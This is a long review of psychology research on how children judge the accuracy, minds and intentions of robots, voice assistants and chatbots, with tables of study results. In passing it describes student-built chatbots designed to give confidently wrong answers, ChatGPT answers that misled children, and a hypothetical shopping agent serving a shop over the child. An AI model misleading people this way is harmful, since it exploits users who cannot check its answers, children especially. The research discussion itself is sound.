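Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2024), in *Can we Google That?*, asked 205 children aged 4 to 12 what the internet, Google and Amazon's Alexa could answer. Older children were more likely to say these sources could answer questions about celebrities and the near future, such as Sunday's weather, and less likely to say they could answer questions about a friend's birthday or who would win a film award in ten years. Children under 6 were divided but still confident in their answers.

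The older children's view makes sense for a search engine, which usually has no access to a friend's birthday. It makes less sense for an AI agent with access to the family's calendar and contacts. A child who has learned that machines know little about ordinary people may underestimate what such an agent could reveal about Sam.

Children also have to learn that some questions can't be answered. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025) asked 124 children aged 5 to 12 to choose the better of two smart speakers. For example, one speaker gave an exact figure for the number of leaves on all the trees in the world, while the other replied that nobody could answer that precisely. Younger children more often chose the speaker that gave the exact figure. Most children preferred the speaker that admitted ignorance from about age 8 when the question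 was about the future, and from about age 10 when it was about an uncountable number.

Young children may also accept a poor explanation because it comes from a machine. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 310 American children aged 4 to 6 with questions such as how fish breathe underwater. Children chose between a voice assistant and another child in one experiment, and between a voice assistant and a teacher in the other. One of the two always gave a real explanation, for example about gills and oxygen, while the other gave a circular one, such as that fish breathe under the water and don't move around on land.

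In both experiments, children preferred to ask the voice assistant and to accept its explanations. When the alternative was another child, the quality of the assistant's explanations made no significant difference. Haber and colleagues suggest that children judge explanations from people by their quality but may not apply the same standard to voice assistants. The second experiment, which used a teacher instead of a child, only partly supports this. Of the children who sided with the assistant over the five questions, more did so when it gave the real explanations. When the teacher gave the real explanations, children no longer rated the assistant as better at answering science questions.

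The comparison also favoured the voice assistant, because each child heard about the one they knew best, while the teacher and the other child were shown only as pictures. The experimenter read out every answer, so the results show what children expect of Alexa or Siri more than how they respond to one.

### Why do the results differ?

The table lists the main experiments. It includes whether the machine ever made a mistake, because an experiment in which it never did cannot show how children react to mistakes.

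| Study | Children | Informants | Was the machine ever wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danovitch and Alzahabi | Preschoolers from age 3 | Two computers | One of the two was | Children trusted the accurate computer |
| Li and Yow | 120 aged 3–5, Singapore | One robot or one adult | For some children | Younger children trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate adult |
| *Living in a digital ecology* | 180, average age 4, China | One voice assistant, robot or person | For some children | Accuracy affected trust in machines but not in people |
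| Flanagan and colleagues | 168 aged 4–7, US | One robot or one woman | From the fifth round | Trust dropped after two mistakes |
| Di Dio and colleagues | 94 aged 3–9, Italy | One robot or one person at a time | In the middle of the game | No overall difference between robot and person |
| Stower and colleagues | 111 aged 3–6, online | Robot against person | In one of three pairings | Children chose the reliable one, and the robot if both were reliable |
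| *People Do Not Always Know Best* | Aged 3 and 5, Canada | Accurate robot against inaccurate person | Never | Age 3 split evenly; age 5 chose the robot |
| Goldman and colleagues | Aged 3 and 5 | Accurate robot against inaccurate person, using gestures | Never | Age 3 hesitated; age 5 chose the robot |
| Oxford dissertation | 107, average age 5½, China | Robot against person, four subjects | For some children | Children mostly chose the accurate one, less clearly in physical science |
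| Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch | 80 in each of two studies, aged 4–5 and 7–8 | Voice assistant and person | It had no track record | Older children took facts to the assistant and personal questions to the person |
| Haber and colleagues | 310 aged 4–6, US | Voice assistant against child or teacher | No, but some explanations were circular | Children preferred the assistant |

Some results seem to conflict because the children faced different choices. Children in Li and Yow's study trusted an accurate robot and an accurate adult equally, while those in the experiment by Stower and colleagues preferred the robot. But each child in Li and Yow's study met only one informant, so they never had to choose between a robot and a person. A child who finds the two equally believable still has to choose when they disagree, and a slight liking for the robot could decide it.

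That liking may not last. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* notes that children's initial excitement about robots could have influenced the results, and that videos may not capture how children respond to a real robot. The live experiments by Geiskkovitch and by Di Dio and their colleagues gave less clear results than the video experiments, although they also differed from them in other ways.

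Age explains some of the disagreement. *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants* found that 4-year-olds preferred to ask a person for information, while 5-year-olds showed a growing preference for a technological source. But trust in machines doesn't rise steadily with age. Flanagan and colleagues found more scepticism among 6- and 7-year-olds than among 4- and 5-year-olds, and in Haber and colleagues' experiment with teachers, 6-year-olds favoured the teacher more than 4-year-olds did.

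The effect of culture is harder to judge. The two experiments that most clearly show children forgiving an inaccurate person took place in Singapore and China, but both also used a single informant, which could explain the result instead. None of the studies in the table compares children in different countries. Experience with machines may also matter. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, while Haber and colleagues cite a more recent figure that 41% of American children have a smart speaker at home.

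Despite these differences, most of the experiments that varied a machine's accuracy found that it affected children's trust. There is also fairly good evidence that the youngest children forgive an inaccurate person more readily than an inaccurate robot. *Living in a digital ecology* tested this directly, as did Li and Yow. The hesitation of 3-year-olds in the two studies with a faultless robot is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

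### Does it help if a robot seems human?

A 2021 meta-analysis pooled 20 studies in which children aged 3 to 17, with an average age of about 8, met a real robot. The researchers separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as a child's willingness to tell it a secret. When they analysed the two together, they found that children trusted a robot's competence slightly less when it looked or behaved more like a human. They suggest that children may expect more of a human-like robot and then find that it falls short.

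This finding is tentative. The overall effect was small, at about 0.17 standard deviations, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed trust in competence alone. A study would need 491 children in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, but the studies that compared separate groups averaged only 38 participants. The researchers also counted making errors as a human-like feature, which makes it harder to tell what lowered trust.

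The meta-analysis suggested that children trusted a robot's competence more after it made an error, which contradicts most of the naming experiments. Only three measurements supported that result, so the naming experiments are the better guide. The findings with Nao and Cozmo suggest that a robot's shape matters less to children aged 3 and 5 than its record of accuracy. But a truck-shaped robot can talk and respond in human-like ways, so the findings do not rule out an effect of behaviour.

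### Believing a machine and letting it act

In all these experiments, the machine provided information and the child decided whether to ask for it or believe it. The silent robots in the study by Goldman and colleagues used gestures only to inform. The doll game comes closest to testing trust in a machine's actions, because the robot made a choice and the child saw how it turned out. But the child then made a separate guess, and every child received stickers whatever happened. None of the machines spent a child's money or sent a message in the child's name.

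The naming experiment also makes errors unusually easy to notice, because a 4-year-old knows that a machine is wrong when it calls a ball a shoe. But a child who asks an agent to send someone a present may not know the address, and may not hear for weeks that the parcel went to the wrong house, so the agent will seem to have made no mistakes until then.

These experiments also don't show whether children judge a machine's answers separately from its actions. Children can distinguish a person who is good at naming toys from one who is good at mending them, but they may not realise that a voice assistant that answers questions about fish correctly could be bad at shopping. To test this directly, researchers could have a robot pack a child's school bag, sometimes leaving something out, and record whether the child checks the bag before letting the robot pack the next one.

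## How well do children and teenagers judge what chatbots tell them?

A chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice than a robot calling a ball a shoe, because they read as fluently as its correct answers and appear unpredictably among them. Many are also about things the child can't check. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) points out that tools such as ChatGPT have no built-in sign of whether an answer is valid, so users have to check for themselves. It also cites research in which children were more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar subjects.

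A child who misses a chatbot's mistakes can greatly overestimate its reliability, as the track-record formula shows. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 questions and gets 6 wrong, but the child notices only one of the mistakes. Based on the full record, the chatbot's estimated chance of being right next time is 35/42, or 0.83. Based on what the child noticed, it is 40/42, or 0.95. If all six mistakes were among ten questions about local history, the estimate for the next local history question should be only 5/12, or 0.42. A child with one overall impression of the chatbot will also miss this weakness in local history. Asking more questions won't help unless the child starts checking the answers.

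It may be unclear which model earned a chatbot's track record. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, report that pupils in a French classroom mostly used one OpenAI model, but some had to switch to chatbots running other models when the first website failed. A pupil who had learned how far to trust the first chatbot would have had to learn this again for the second.

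### Whom children say they would ask

Researchers have studied children's trust in chatbots in two main ways. Some ask children which source they trust or prefer, while others show them a wrong answer and record whether they accept it. The results can differ, since a child who says chatbots are unreliable may still copy a chatbot's answer into her homework.

In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard of the University of Michigan asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. In three paired choices, 98% of the children chose a doctor over a chatbot, 96% chose a doctor over a grown-up, and only 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. When children explained the last choice, 38% mentioned how credible the source was, and 19% mentioned their relationship with a person or how comfortable they would feel.

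Preferring a doctor is sensible, but participants in this study received no health advice, so we can't tell from it what children would do with bad advice. Doctors are also rarely available at night. In the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, 33% of the 10- to 17-year-olds who had used an AI assistant or companion had asked one about their physical health. Some of them might well have said they would rather ask a doctor.

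*"Hey Curio, Can You Tell Me More?"* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines both children's questions to an AI system and their trust in it. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper and two other studies as evidence that children often overestimate how knowledgeable and reliable conversational systems are. It also criticizes researchers' usual measures of trust, a survey afterwards or a thumbs up or down, because they don't reveal the child's reasons.

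Longer studies could show whether children's opinions of AI change with ordinary use. Harvard's *Science and Curiosity with AI* invites families to a study in which children ask an app called Curio the Catbot questions several times a week for two weeks, and talk about AI at the start and end. The app's mistakes would affect children's trust only if the children noticed them.

### Do they accept wrong answers?

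In another Michigan project, *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, children aged 7 to 14 see an informant make a grammatical error and then choose whom to ask next. In the first 149 of a planned 288 responses, older children were better at spotting the error. But chatbots seldom make grammatical mistakes, so this skill may not protect a child from a well-written false statement.

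In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 girls from American middle schools screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of which were wrong. The girls marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and explained why. Although they had discussed ChatGPT's potential for bias earlier in the session, they marked the wrong answers as correct 59% of the time.

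| What ChatGPT got wrong | First group (14 girls) who marked it correct | Second group (12 girls) who marked it correct |
|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication | 36% | 67% |
| A list of research papers | 58% | 50% |
| How to add a line break to a comment in Google Docs | 79% | 67% |

The multiplication was 32,874 × 34,918. Solyst and colleagues list ChatGPT's answer as 1,147,010, but the correct answer is 1,147,894,332. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 gives 900 million, which shows that ChatGPT's answer is far too small. Very few girls in the second group tried the calculation. Many assumed that ChatGPT could do whatever a calculator can.

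ChatGPT had also shown its working, which some girls took as a sign that the answer was right. Others, in the first group, noticed problems in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and some of their classmates then copied them. This probably explains why the first group did so much better on that question. Because some girls copied, the 36% partly reflects who they were sitting near.

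For the other two questions, the girls judged the answers by how they looked. They pointed to the numbered steps in the Google Docs instructions and to the specific dates in the list of papers. Solyst and colleagues call this "aesthetic legitimacy".

Current chatbots can do this multiplication, so the 59% is not an estimate of how often children accept wrong answers today. The girls also saw screenshots chosen by researchers and couldn't ask ChatGPT their own questions. Their reasons for believing wrong answers will likely still apply to newer chatbots, because numbered steps and exact dates can make a false answer convincing whichever model produces it.

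Wrong answers can also affect what students learn. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a programming course for 153 high-school students in Taiwan, some of whom used ChatGPT as a teaching assistant for three weeks. Those students scored lower on tests and were less confident in their programming than the others. The researchers blamed unclear explanations, errors and overreliance. Test scores alone can't separate those causes, and a student who rejects every wrong answer could still learn little from an unclear explanation.

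### A chatbot that is wrong on purpose

Ozturk and colleagues studied trust by having 115 learners aged roughly 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. The learners wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and set four sliders for how confident, transparent, formal and assertive it should be. They made 119 chatbots and tested them on themselves and one another.

Middle-school students aged 10 to 13 built 34 chatbots for hobbies or fun. They designed five to give wrong answers and another five to talk nonsense or wander off the subject. One student who had made both a science chatbot and a false one called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well."

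This student was using a different meaning of trust, which is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who builds a chatbot to give wrong answers knows what to expect from it, much as a child who has identified a liar can learn something from the liar's claims. But other people could be misled. Another student turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on the chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, but chose medium confidence for a study chatbot so that it would accept corrections. A classmate who didn't know about those settings might reasonably have believed the chatbot that was built to be wrong.

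Judging a system by its purpose could be especially misleading with an AI agent. If a shop builds an agent to sell its products, the agent serves its purpose whenever it picks one of them, whether or not Sam would like it. The child would have to ask whose purpose the agent is meant to serve.

Ozturk and colleagues don't report how many students thought this way. Their evidence suggests that, even by this standard, students overestimated how well their chatbots worked. The researchers used an AI model to score 61 of the chatbots from 1 to 4 on how closely they followed their makers' designs. The middle schoolers' hobby chatbots averaged 2.56, the lowest of any group. Across all 61, only 45% of messages met the standard for serving the chatbot's stated purpose.

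Middle schoolers also seemed to want more confidence from a chatbot, while high schoolers, aged 14 to 18, seemed to want more transparency. On sliders from 1 to 3, middle schoolers set confidence to 2.62 and transparency to 2.28 on average, compared with 2.29 and 2.59 for high schoolers. In interviews, the older students more often said that a trustworthy chatbot should admit its limits.

This contrast comes from only 24 middle schoolers and 15 high schoolers. The middle schoolers made 58 chatbots, so the comparison has fewer independent observations than chatbots. The middle schoolers attended a two-day summer camp, while the high schoolers took a six-week online course, so either the teaching or the students' ages could explain the difference.

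The other 76 learners were in second or third grade, and the researchers did not ask them directly about trust. Their teachers kept notes instead. One teacher reported that a pupil couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten everybody's picnic.

### Whom does a warm chatbot appeal to?

Developers can change how much young people trust a chatbot without making it more accurate. In the preprint *I am here for you* (December 2025), Kim, Xie and Yang had 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 read two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a project. The "relational" chatbot was warm and told the student that it cared and would always be there to listen. The "transparent" chatbot was also supportive, but it had a more informational tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Both encouraged the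 student to talk to the group again.

The adolescents gave the warm chatbot 3.95 out of 5 for trust and the transparent one 3.64. The gap in emotional closeness was larger (3.62 versus 2.83). Their helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly.

Of the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Their parents, who read the same conversations and chose a style for their child, were more cautious, and 53% chose the warm chatbot and 29% the transparent one. A parent and child who set up a chatbot together may disagree about how it should talk.

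Adolescents who preferred the warm style had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. On a scale where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, family relationships scored 46.6 in the warm-style group and 51.9 in the transparent-style group, while anxiety scored 51.3 and 44.9. Both groups were fairly close to average, so these results don't describe adolescents in crisis. They also can't show whether loneliness or stress makes a warm chatbot more attractive, or whether something else explains both the difficulties and the preference.

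The result for trust is less certain than the one for closeness. Kim and colleagues measured trust with a single question, and they do not list the effect on trust among those that held up after they controlled for factors such as how often adolescents used ChatGPT. The participants also read somebody else's conversation instead of having their own. Neither chatbot said anything false, so the experiment does not show whether warmth would make a wrong answer more believable.

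### Would it help if chatbots admitted doubt?

To calibrate their trust, children have to lose more trust in wrong answers than in right ones. Making them doubt every answer would reduce overtrust but wouldn't achieve this.

A chatbot could help children judge its answers by saying when it is unsure. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. It says "I'm not sure" about 8 of its wrong answers and 9 of its right ones. A child who checked only those 17 answers would catch 8 of the 10 mistakes. If the chatbot said "I'm not sure" every time, the warning wouldn't help the child decide which answers to check.

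*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026) found that learners adopted fewer incorrect answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. The paper concludes that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible. These results concern learners in general, and children may respond differently.

Young children may dislike a hesitant chatbot. In the smart-speaker experiment by Girouard-Hallam and colleagues, younger children often preferred an impossibly exact answer to an admission of ignorance. None of the elementary pupils in Ozturk and colleagues' study set their chatbot's confidence to low. A company that wanted to please young users would therefore have a reason to make its chatbot sound confident.

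The confidence slider in that study also shows why words of doubt can mislead. The low setting prompted the chatbot to use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and the high setting prompted it to state answers directly, whether or not the answers were right. Ozturk and colleagues therefore added a separate bar showing the model's confidence in each answer, to help students notice the difference between the wording and the model's confidence. The bar is useful only if that confidence matches how often the model is right.

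### Labels and sources

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tested "AI-generated" labels with 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China. Each student saw six replies that AI bots had written to social media posts and six news posts with AI-generated images. The researchers randomly assigned students to see no labels, simple labels or more detailed ones. The detailed label on the images said that the AI had learned from many other images and that readers should be careful.

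The simple label increased students' trust in the bots and their willingness to interact with them, but reduced their trust in the news posts. The detailed label made students less willing to share the news. In interviews, some students said that labels reduced their uncertainty about whom they were talking to, while others treated labels on news as a warning.

Half of the news stories were true and half were false, so the experiment could have shown whether labels helped students tell them apart. Chen and colleagues found no measurable effect of a story's truth on how much students trusted it. Labels changed how much students trusted the material, but there is no evidence they made that trust more accurate. The experiment had 54 usable questionnaires across three groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test labels on a chatbot's answers, where users usually already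 know that the answer comes from AI.

Showing sources seems more promising, because a source gives the child something to check. Several students in Ozturk and colleagues' study had this idea. One high schooler wanted to give a physics chatbot textbooks as sources and restrict it to the course. Ozturk and colleagues also cite earlier work by Van Brummelen and colleagues, in which children's trust in voice assistants shifted most when they learned where the assistants got their information.

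But sources help only if children open them. The wrong list of research papers in the guessing game looked like a list of sources, with titles, authors and years, and about half the girls accepted it. In Henan, one student said they would look for sources, but only a few students described checking anything. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* found that most participants struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors even with reading materials and internet access, though these participants were also learners in general rather than children specifically. A useful test would show children a chatbot's answers, some with sources that contradict them, and record how many children notice.

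### Can lessons about AI teach better judgment?

Seeing a chatbot fail can quickly change a child's opinion of it. After Solyst and colleagues revealed the right answers, the girls found it easier to name drawbacks of ChatGPT. One asked why anyone should trust it with medical questions if it couldn't multiply, though poor multiplication is weak evidence of poor medical knowledge. Some of the girls still went on to suggest that AI could solve cancer or world hunger. The researchers didn't test the girls on new answers, so they may have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting mistakes.

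Other teachers and researchers have children find the mistakes themselves. In AI Puzzlers, a game from the University of Washington, children work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and then watch an AI system try. They can see whether the AI's finished grid is right without specialist knowledge. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025), players aged 6 to 12 assumed the AI would solve the puzzles as they did, and its mistakes surprised them.

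The game also has a button that makes the AI explain its solution. The University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) notes that the explanation is often inaccurate even when the solution is right, which is a useful lesson for anyone who treats an explanation as proof. But the newest models solve most puzzles of this kind, so the game will need harder ones. Children who remember only that AI is bad at puzzles will have an outdated view of what it can do.

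Teachers can plant mistakes for children to find instead of waiting for a chatbot to make them. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes software that lets young children give a toy a personality and talk to it. An instructor can make the toy state false facts, which the children then check against a text they have read. The text gives them a reliable source to check against, which they usually lack with a chatbot. The exercise doesn't establish whether they will go on to check answers when nobody has given them the right text.

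The best evidence on what pupils do after a lesson comes from Clerc and colleagues, who studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, and practised improving questions and judging answers. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. The pupils were not told that three of the six suggestions left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

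| What pupils did | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Used a suggested question that was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a suggested question that was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were slightly better. They seem to have become better calibrated, not just more suspicious, because they mostly still used the good suggestions. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because the difference between the workshop's effects on complete and incomplete questions was not statistically significant, though the improvement in judging answers was.

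Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, not at random, so the classes may have differed beforehand. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The test took place only two days after the workshop, so the study can't show whether the habits last.

The workshop mainly taught pupils to notice incomplete questions and unsatisfactory answers. It did not cover checking facts against other sources, which pupils would need to do to catch a complete, relevant but false answer. That may be why Puppart and Aru (2025) got a less encouraging result. They reported that a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

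Watching students work is more informative than asking them what they have learned. In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. After Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, students reported knowing more about made-up answers, yet many still built chatbots that sounded as confident as possible.

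The French pupils' habit of fixing an incomplete request before sending it would be even more useful with an agent, because the agent might spend the money before the child thinks to add a budget.

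## What intentions do children think machines have?

A child who adds a budget to a request has thought about what the agent might do without one. To predict that well, the child needs some idea of what the agent is trying to achieve, and for whom. Psychologists have mostly studied the broader question of how far children think of machines as having minds. Their studies measure children's beliefs, so the results don't depend on whether any machine has a mind.

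### Five beliefs about a machine

Attributing agency to a machine can involve at least five beliefs. Suppose an agent buys Sam a craft kit that he already owns. A child might think that the agent *knew* what Sam owned, *wanted* him to be happy, *chose* the kit when it could have picked something else, *felt* bad afterwards, or *deserves* the blame. A child can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and each affects supervision differently. Thinking that the agent knows what Sam owns gives a child a reason not to check its choice, while a child who thinks it feels bad may just be reluctant to complain.

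In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) examined which of these beliefs children tend to hold together. They showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner), an Amazon Alexa smart speaker and a humanoid Nao robot. They asked questions such as whether each machine could think, feel pain or get upset, and scored the answers from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

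The children's answers fell into three groups. The first was about experiences such as hunger, pain and fear. The second was about the mind, including thinking, choosing to move or talk, and knowing good from bad. The third was about whether it was wrong to hit the machine or shout at it.

Children gave Nao an average of 1.19 for mind, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66. A score of 1 means "a little bit", so on average they didn't think even Nao and Alexa had much of a mind. Yet all three scored about 1.9 on whether it was wrong to mistreat them. Some children may have been thinking of the machine's feelings and others of its price. One 10-year-old said that shouting would make the robot sad, and another said that it might break the microphone.

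Beliefs about feelings also depended on the machine. For Alexa, children's answers about emotions were correlated with their answers about thinking, but not with those about hunger or pain. They seemed to picture something that could think and have emotions without a body. For Roomba, answers about "choosing to move" were correlated with answers about bodily experiences rather than thinking.

*A Robot Is Not Worth Another* asked children about the mental states of a person and two robots, Nao and Robovie. These questions were separate from the questionnaire, which did not ask what the machines wanted. When ratings for the person and the robots were combined, children rated intentions and desires higher than emotions, knowledge, perception or imagination. They also credited the person with much more of a mind than either robot, and Nao with more than Robovie.

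### The robot in the closet

The best-known study of older children's beliefs is *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). In it, 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled robot with arms and a head. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

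| What children said about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| It was interested in the aquarium | 90% | 73% | 63% |
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |

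Children did not treat the robot Robovie as a person or as an ordinary object. 54% said it was wrong to put it in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Most thought it had feelings, but very few objected to someone owning it. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether it was alive, 38% would not say yes or no, and some described it as in between.

These percentages partly reflect a well-written script. Robovie told the children that its feelings were hurt, and hidden operators controlled it because no robot of the time could have held the whole conversation alone. The study therefore shows what children believe about a machine that behaves very much like a person, rather than about machines in general.

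The children might also have been playing along, as people do with a puppet. Kahn and colleagues think this unlikely, because the children mostly kept to their views throughout a long interview. The researchers also cite a study by Rachel Severson, who asked children aged 7 and 10 directly whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Those who credited it with feelings said they were not pretending.

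Robovie's one planned mistake is more relevant to supervision. The robot complimented each child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange. Every child remembered the mistake afterwards, but 58% had not corrected it at the time. When asked why, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward. A child who thinks an agent has feelings might likewise notice a wrong address and say nothing.

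### What changes with age?

Children generally see less of a mind in machines as they get older. In the study of household devices, the mind score fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age, or 1.1 points between ages 4 and 11. Scores for experiences and moral treatment also fell. Children who had used more kinds of technology did not answer significantly differently, although Flanagan and colleagues did not ask how often they had used it.

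Research on voice assistants shows a similar trend. Girouard reported that 4- and 5-year-olds attributed more human-like characteristics to an unfamiliar assistant than 7- and 8-year-olds did. The Digital Wellness Lab (2024) notes that children often call these assistants smart or say they could be friends, and that younger children are more likely to believe the assistant is human or to want its company when lonely. The Lab draws on several studies, including one of a familiar voice assistant by Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021).

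The 9- and 12-year-olds gave similar answers about Robovie overall, while the 15-year-olds were more doubtful about its feelings and about friendship with it. Even so, 70% of them called it intelligent. Children can therefore come to doubt a machine's feelings while staying confident in its knowledge.

Other beliefs hardly change with age. Children of all ages in the household-device study rated Alexa, Roomba and Nao as more like a computer than a person. In the Robovie study, the interviewer said that another child thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling the robot. That child was right, but 81% of participants disagreed, with no difference between 9- and 15-year-olds.

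It's less clear whether the decline with age applies to generative AI. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a "SmartBot" that could write text and make pictures. Only 5% thought it was alive and 22% thought it had feelings, but 49% said it could think for itself and 51% said it chose to do things. The children's answers did not differ significantly by age.

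Langer and colleagues suggest that AI without a body may blur the line between machine and agent for longer. But with a sample of 37, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of age. The questions may not have worked well either, because children gave the human teacher in the story only about half of the possible points for being alive, having feelings, having friends and being able to take offence. Some children may have thought of her as a made-up character.

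### Does a machine need a mind to be believed?

In 2020, Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman published two experiments suggesting that very young children need more than accuracy before they believe a machine. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) reports that in the first, they repeated the naming experiment with 60 three-year-olds and two Nao robots. The children preferred to learn new names from the accurate robot, and this preference was stronger among those who thought the robots could think and make decisions.

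The second experiment replaced the robots with two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to start each machine's voice, the same robotic voice as before. The 47 three-year-olds recognised which machine had been accurate, but did not consistently believe the new names it gave. How much agency they saw in the machines made no difference.

One possible explanation is that a track record is useful only if whatever produced it will also produce the next answer. A child who thinks a machine knows the names of things has a reason to expect more correct names, but a child who thinks that pulling a string plays a recording has no such reason, because the next recording could contain anything.

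The experiments don't establish that the children responded as they did because they saw a mind in the machine. The robots also had faces and talked with a woman on screen, and any of these differences could have affected the children. The result conflicts with Danovitch and Alzahabi's experiment, in which children of the same age trusted an accurate computer.

Accuracy seems to count for more as children get older. The 5-year-olds in the study by Goldman and colleagues sided with an accurate robot that showed few signs of agency. Ozturk and colleagues cite *Honest machines?*, a review by Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, for the broader finding that older children are less swayed by human-like features but more likely to trust the information machines give. Brink suggests in BOLD's *The social robot teacher* that designers might want agent-like robots for younger children but should be careful about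 using them with older ones.

As children get older, they start to care what kind of mind a machine has. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9, using pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour. The researchers told the children that one robot could understand and remember things, another could feel happiness and love, and a third could feel hunger and pain.

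In the last study, 96 children chose between robots that gave different names for an object or donated different numbers of toys, stickers and cookies to charity. Children from about age 7½ believed the thinking robot over the loving one about names, but showed no preference between them when deciding how much to give. Younger children did not make this distinction.

None of these robots had a track record, so the children relied entirely on what the researchers said about them. Similarly, if a company advertises that its shopping agent "understands" what friends like, an 8-year-old who has never seen it choose anything may trust its choices more than a 6-year-old would.

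### A robot that asks for help

A machine can also gain children's trust by admitting that it has a problem. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 each played a tablet game with a small robot in which both players searched for gold. Four times, the robot said that its camera had stopped working or that it did not know which square to pick. It then asked some children for help and told the others that it would make its own choice. It also told half of the children in each group that it felt scared or stressed.

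Children who had heard requests for help rated their trust in the robot at 2.72 out of 3, compared with 2.43 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Emotional language did not significantly affect trust, although children felt closer to an emotional robot if it asked for help than if it only described its distress.

Children trusted the robot more when it asked for help, although this did not change what they believed about its mind. They may have been responding to its behaviour. The robot that didn't ask for help guessed when it couldn't see the game, which would be a sensible reason to trust it less. The trust questions were also about honesty and trustworthiness in general, not about whether the robot would choose the right square.

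When an agent running an errand asks for help, a question such as "Is this Sam's address?" could give the child a chance to catch a mistake. But the question may also make the agent seem more trustworthy than it is. The experiment did not compare a reliable robot with an unreliable one, so it can't show whether children's trust would match the agent's reliability.

### Whom do children blame?

In the household-device study, Flanagan and colleagues also described a machine doing something harmless or harmful. For each act, they asked whether the machine did it on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do it or could have chosen otherwise.

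| What the machine did | "On purpose" | "Could have chosen otherwise" |
|---|---|---|
| Roomba did a harmless task | 72% | 57% |
| Alexa did a harmless task | 68% | 58% |
| Nao did a harmless task | 69% | 54% |
| Roomba hurt someone's toe | 3% | 74% |
| Nao hurt someone's toe | 7% | 82% |
| Alexa made someone cry | 24% | 79% |
| Nao made someone cry | 19% | 84% |

Most children thought that the machine had not meant to cause harm but could have avoided it. Adults often judge a careless person much the same way. Children who said the machine could have avoided the harm also tended to think it had more of a mind.

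Flanagan and colleagues found that older children were more likely to see a machine's actions as fixed by its program. For harmless acts, this began at about age 8. For harmful acts, children up to age 9 still said more often than chance that the machine had a choice, but 10- and 11-year-olds did not.

Children may also understand "on purpose" differently as they get older. Younger children might take it to mean that the machine intended the act, and older children that somebody designed the machine to do it. This could explain why older children were more likely to say a harmless act was on purpose, even though they were less likely to believe the machine had a choice.

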